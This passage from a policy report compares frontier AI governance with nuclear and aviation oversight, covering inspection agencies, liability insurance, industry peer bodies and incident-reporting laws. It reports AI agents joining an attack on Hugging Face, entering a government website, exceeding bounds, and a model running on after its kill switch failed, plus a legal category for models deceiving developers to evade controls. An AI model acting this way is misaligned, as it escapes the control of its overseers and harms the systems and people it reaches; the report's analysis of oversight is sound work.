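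*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a proposal with four models for an international AI agency: a scientific panel like the one on climate change, a monitoring body like the IAEA, a programme to spread access to the technology, and a shared research laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics centre. Only the monitoring body would have to persuade governments to admit inspectors, which is difficult. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods instead.

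*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* therefore proposes building up to inspections in phases. National AI safety institutes and international summits would come first, followed by trial audits of data centres. An agency could eventually set standards, conduct inspections and share the benefits of AI with its members. Sharing matters because countries accepted nuclear inspections partly to get fuel and technology. But the nuclear system took decades to build, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that AI is advancing too quickly for that.

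Recent diplomacy has produced pledges but no inspectors. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The six countries are Canada, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain. The United States and China had not signed, and neither had Google or Meta. An agency made up of the six countries could test models whose developers consented, but it would have no access to most of the data centres that matter.

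### An insurance pool for AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes copying American nuclear liability law for what it calls "Critical AI Occurrences". Victims would not have to prove that the developer had been careless, and only the developer would be liable. The law would cap the developer's liability, but well above what it could be expected to pay from its own assets, and would require it to carry insurance.

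AI developers could form a liability pool even though there are few of them. The owners of 95 reactors share a charge of up to $15.0 billion. Six AI developers sharing the same sum would owe up to $2.5 billion each, which Google could easily afford, though a newer company might not. A small pool also gives each member more reason to be careful, because each pays a larger share of the bill for its own accident. One of six equal AI developers would pay about 17 percent, while the owner of a single reactor pays only about 1 percent.

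The possible size of the loss is a bigger obstacle. Reactors mostly fail one site at a time, but thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and a single fault or attack could hit them all on the same day. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that nuclear insurers have successfully priced the risk at individual reactor sites. But their policies have limits that protect them from catastrophic losses. The nuclear precedent therefore shows that insurers can price the first $500 million of damage from a reactor, but it provides little evidence about whether they could price an AI catastrophe.

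Deciding which harms qualify would also be harder for AI. Instruments can trace a release of radiation to a plant, but a cyberattack might involve a criminal, one company's AI agent and another company's open model that someone had modified. Making only the developer pay avoids lawsuits over how to divide the bill, but a court would still have to decide which developer, and whether its model made any difference. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident".

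Kierans and colleagues argue that AI companies should be liable for harm even when someone else misuses their systems, just as nuclear operators remain liable if poor security lets a third party cause damage. The comparison works well for a model stolen from a poorly secured server. It is weaker for an open model, whose developer deliberately gave up control and may have little money to pay claims.

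Insurers currently offer AI developers very little cover. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, a tenth of the insurance on a reactor site, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, head of the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it doesn't exist. He has a commercial interest in describing unmet demand, but Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic's insurance had also failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

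Other businesses may lose the cover they have. The broker Aon says more than 90 percent of insured AI risk falls under ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that the organisation that writes standard American policy forms published optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and that the insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" exclusion for any use of AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by the middle of the year. That count probably overstates how much cover insurers have withdrawn. AIG, for example, says it adopts the standard forms automatically, which doesn't mean it puts them in every policy.

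AI developers couldn't buy billions of dollars of insurance today, even if Congress required it. Congress solved the same problem for nuclear power in 1957 with a federal guarantee, and some people in the AI industry now want one. But AI companies are already building without a guarantee, so providing one without conditions would shift risk to taxpayers and give them little in return. Kierans and colleagues suggest a bargain in which a federal body would certify developers' safety practices and certified developers would get a cap on liability.

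Smaller compulsory policies might still help, because insurers often run simulated tests to estimate how often a model will make mistakes, and those tests work as a kind of audit. But an insurer that can lose at most $50 million has no financial reason to look for a failure that would cost $50 billion.

### Could AI companies inspect one another?

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes safety guidance and helps its members share information about threats. Unlike INPO, with which it is sometimes compared, the Forum doesn't send inspectors into its members' laboratories, and it is not known to have disciplined a member.

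Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a stronger body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. 李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says SAFA would support outside tests before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their existing promises.

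| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Every American reactor operator | Several large developers, by choice | Undecided; Meta not expected at first |
| Inspection | Teams spend about two weeks at a plant | None | May test models itself |
| Sanctions | Low grades in front of peers, higher insurance costs, suspension | None made public | None announced |
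| Regulator behind it | The NRC, which can close a plant | None with licensing power | None |

AI has one advantage over nuclear power when it comes to peer inspection. There are so few leading developers that the head of each would quickly hear about another's bad grade. But AI companies compete much more directly than reactor owners did in 1979, and one that explained its training methods to a visiting inspection team could lose its lead.

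Elon Musk has proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Rivals have the expertise and reason to look hard for faults, but they also have reason to exaggerate what they find or to delay a competitor's product. SAFA would therefore probably need permanent staff of its own, as INPO has.

Competition law is another obstacle. If rivals agree to delay their products until each has passed a test, a court may treat the agreement as an illegal restriction of supply. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules. Developers could answer that suspicion more easily if a public official supervised the coordination and any newcomer could join on equal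 terms.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed a body with government backing. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says he compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American stockbrokers fund. Most brokers have to join that authority, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency oversees it. According to 李, the White House considered a public-private regulator for AI and drafted an order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

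SAFA would therefore at first resemble Responsible Care more than INPO. It might write better standards than the chemical industry did, and accredited auditors would help if those standards required results. But a developer that disliked a finding could leave and keep selling its models. Even INPO made little progress at Peach Bottom until the NRC shut the plant.

David Sacks, who now sits on a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could provide some of the missing pressure on companies. He argued that if someone reports a safety problem inside a company under the White House accord, an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover the directors' personal liability for that problem. This would give directors a reason to fix known problems, but also a reason to prefer that problems go unrecorded.

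### Reporting near misses

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In California, the developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The report only has to give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

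The law failed an early test. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but a California official told legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. In September Governor Newsom asked state agencies to recommend, by November 16, ways to cover more loss-of-control incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

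Federal law doesn't fill the gap. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, as CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no data was stolen and investors aren't affected. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but it too focuses on harm that has already happened.

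Aviation learned to collect reports of dangerous events before they led to harm. A law that required reports only of injuries would not have covered the United crew who nearly hit the ground in 1974. According to Fladgate, an automatic kill switch failed on September 20, 2026, and an AI model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it. Other developers could learn from that failure whether or not it hurt anyone.

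*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced SB 53, pointed to aviation's confidential reporting and limited immunity as ways to encourage people to report problems. A researcher cited in *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends that Europe separate AI incident reports from liability and set up independent investigators. The state laws haven't gone that far. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and its law has no equivalent of the FAA's waiver for pilots who report promptly.

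Waiving penalties alone would not be enough for AI, because the reports would come from companies, whereas in aviation they come from individual pilots. A pilot mainly fears losing her licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it. An AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has little to fear from a $1 million fine, but a candid report could help victims win a much larger lawsuit. Legislators could bar the report itself as evidence while leaving victims free to prove the same facts in other ways. They could also let engineers report directly to a body that has no power to punish, as pilots do with NASA, since an engineer may want to report something the company would prefer to keep quiet.

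Such a body would receive many reports. According to Fladgate, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. NASA's scheme receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so the volume is manageable, but only with analysts who can tell a harmless glitch from an early warning.

Industry is trying to build a voluntary system for reporting AI incidents. In August a Nvidia-led alliance of more than 120 technology organisations published plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and no single company would control the findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, told the magazine that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because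 an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. He added that companies can often patch ordinary software faults, but there may be no patch to issue when an agent misuses access it should never have had. The FAA can order every airline to replace a faulty sensor, but developers who receive a warning about an agent's behaviour may only learn what to watch for.

Australia may go further than the American states. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government website containing Medicare statistics, and the public heard about it only when the prime minister disclosed it on September 23. A government review then recommended considering compulsory reports of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and exploring protections for companies that report near misses. On November 10 the government accepted the review and announced that it would legislate for a new regulator and rapid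 incident reports. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government did not say in its announcement whether officials could use a company's report against that company.
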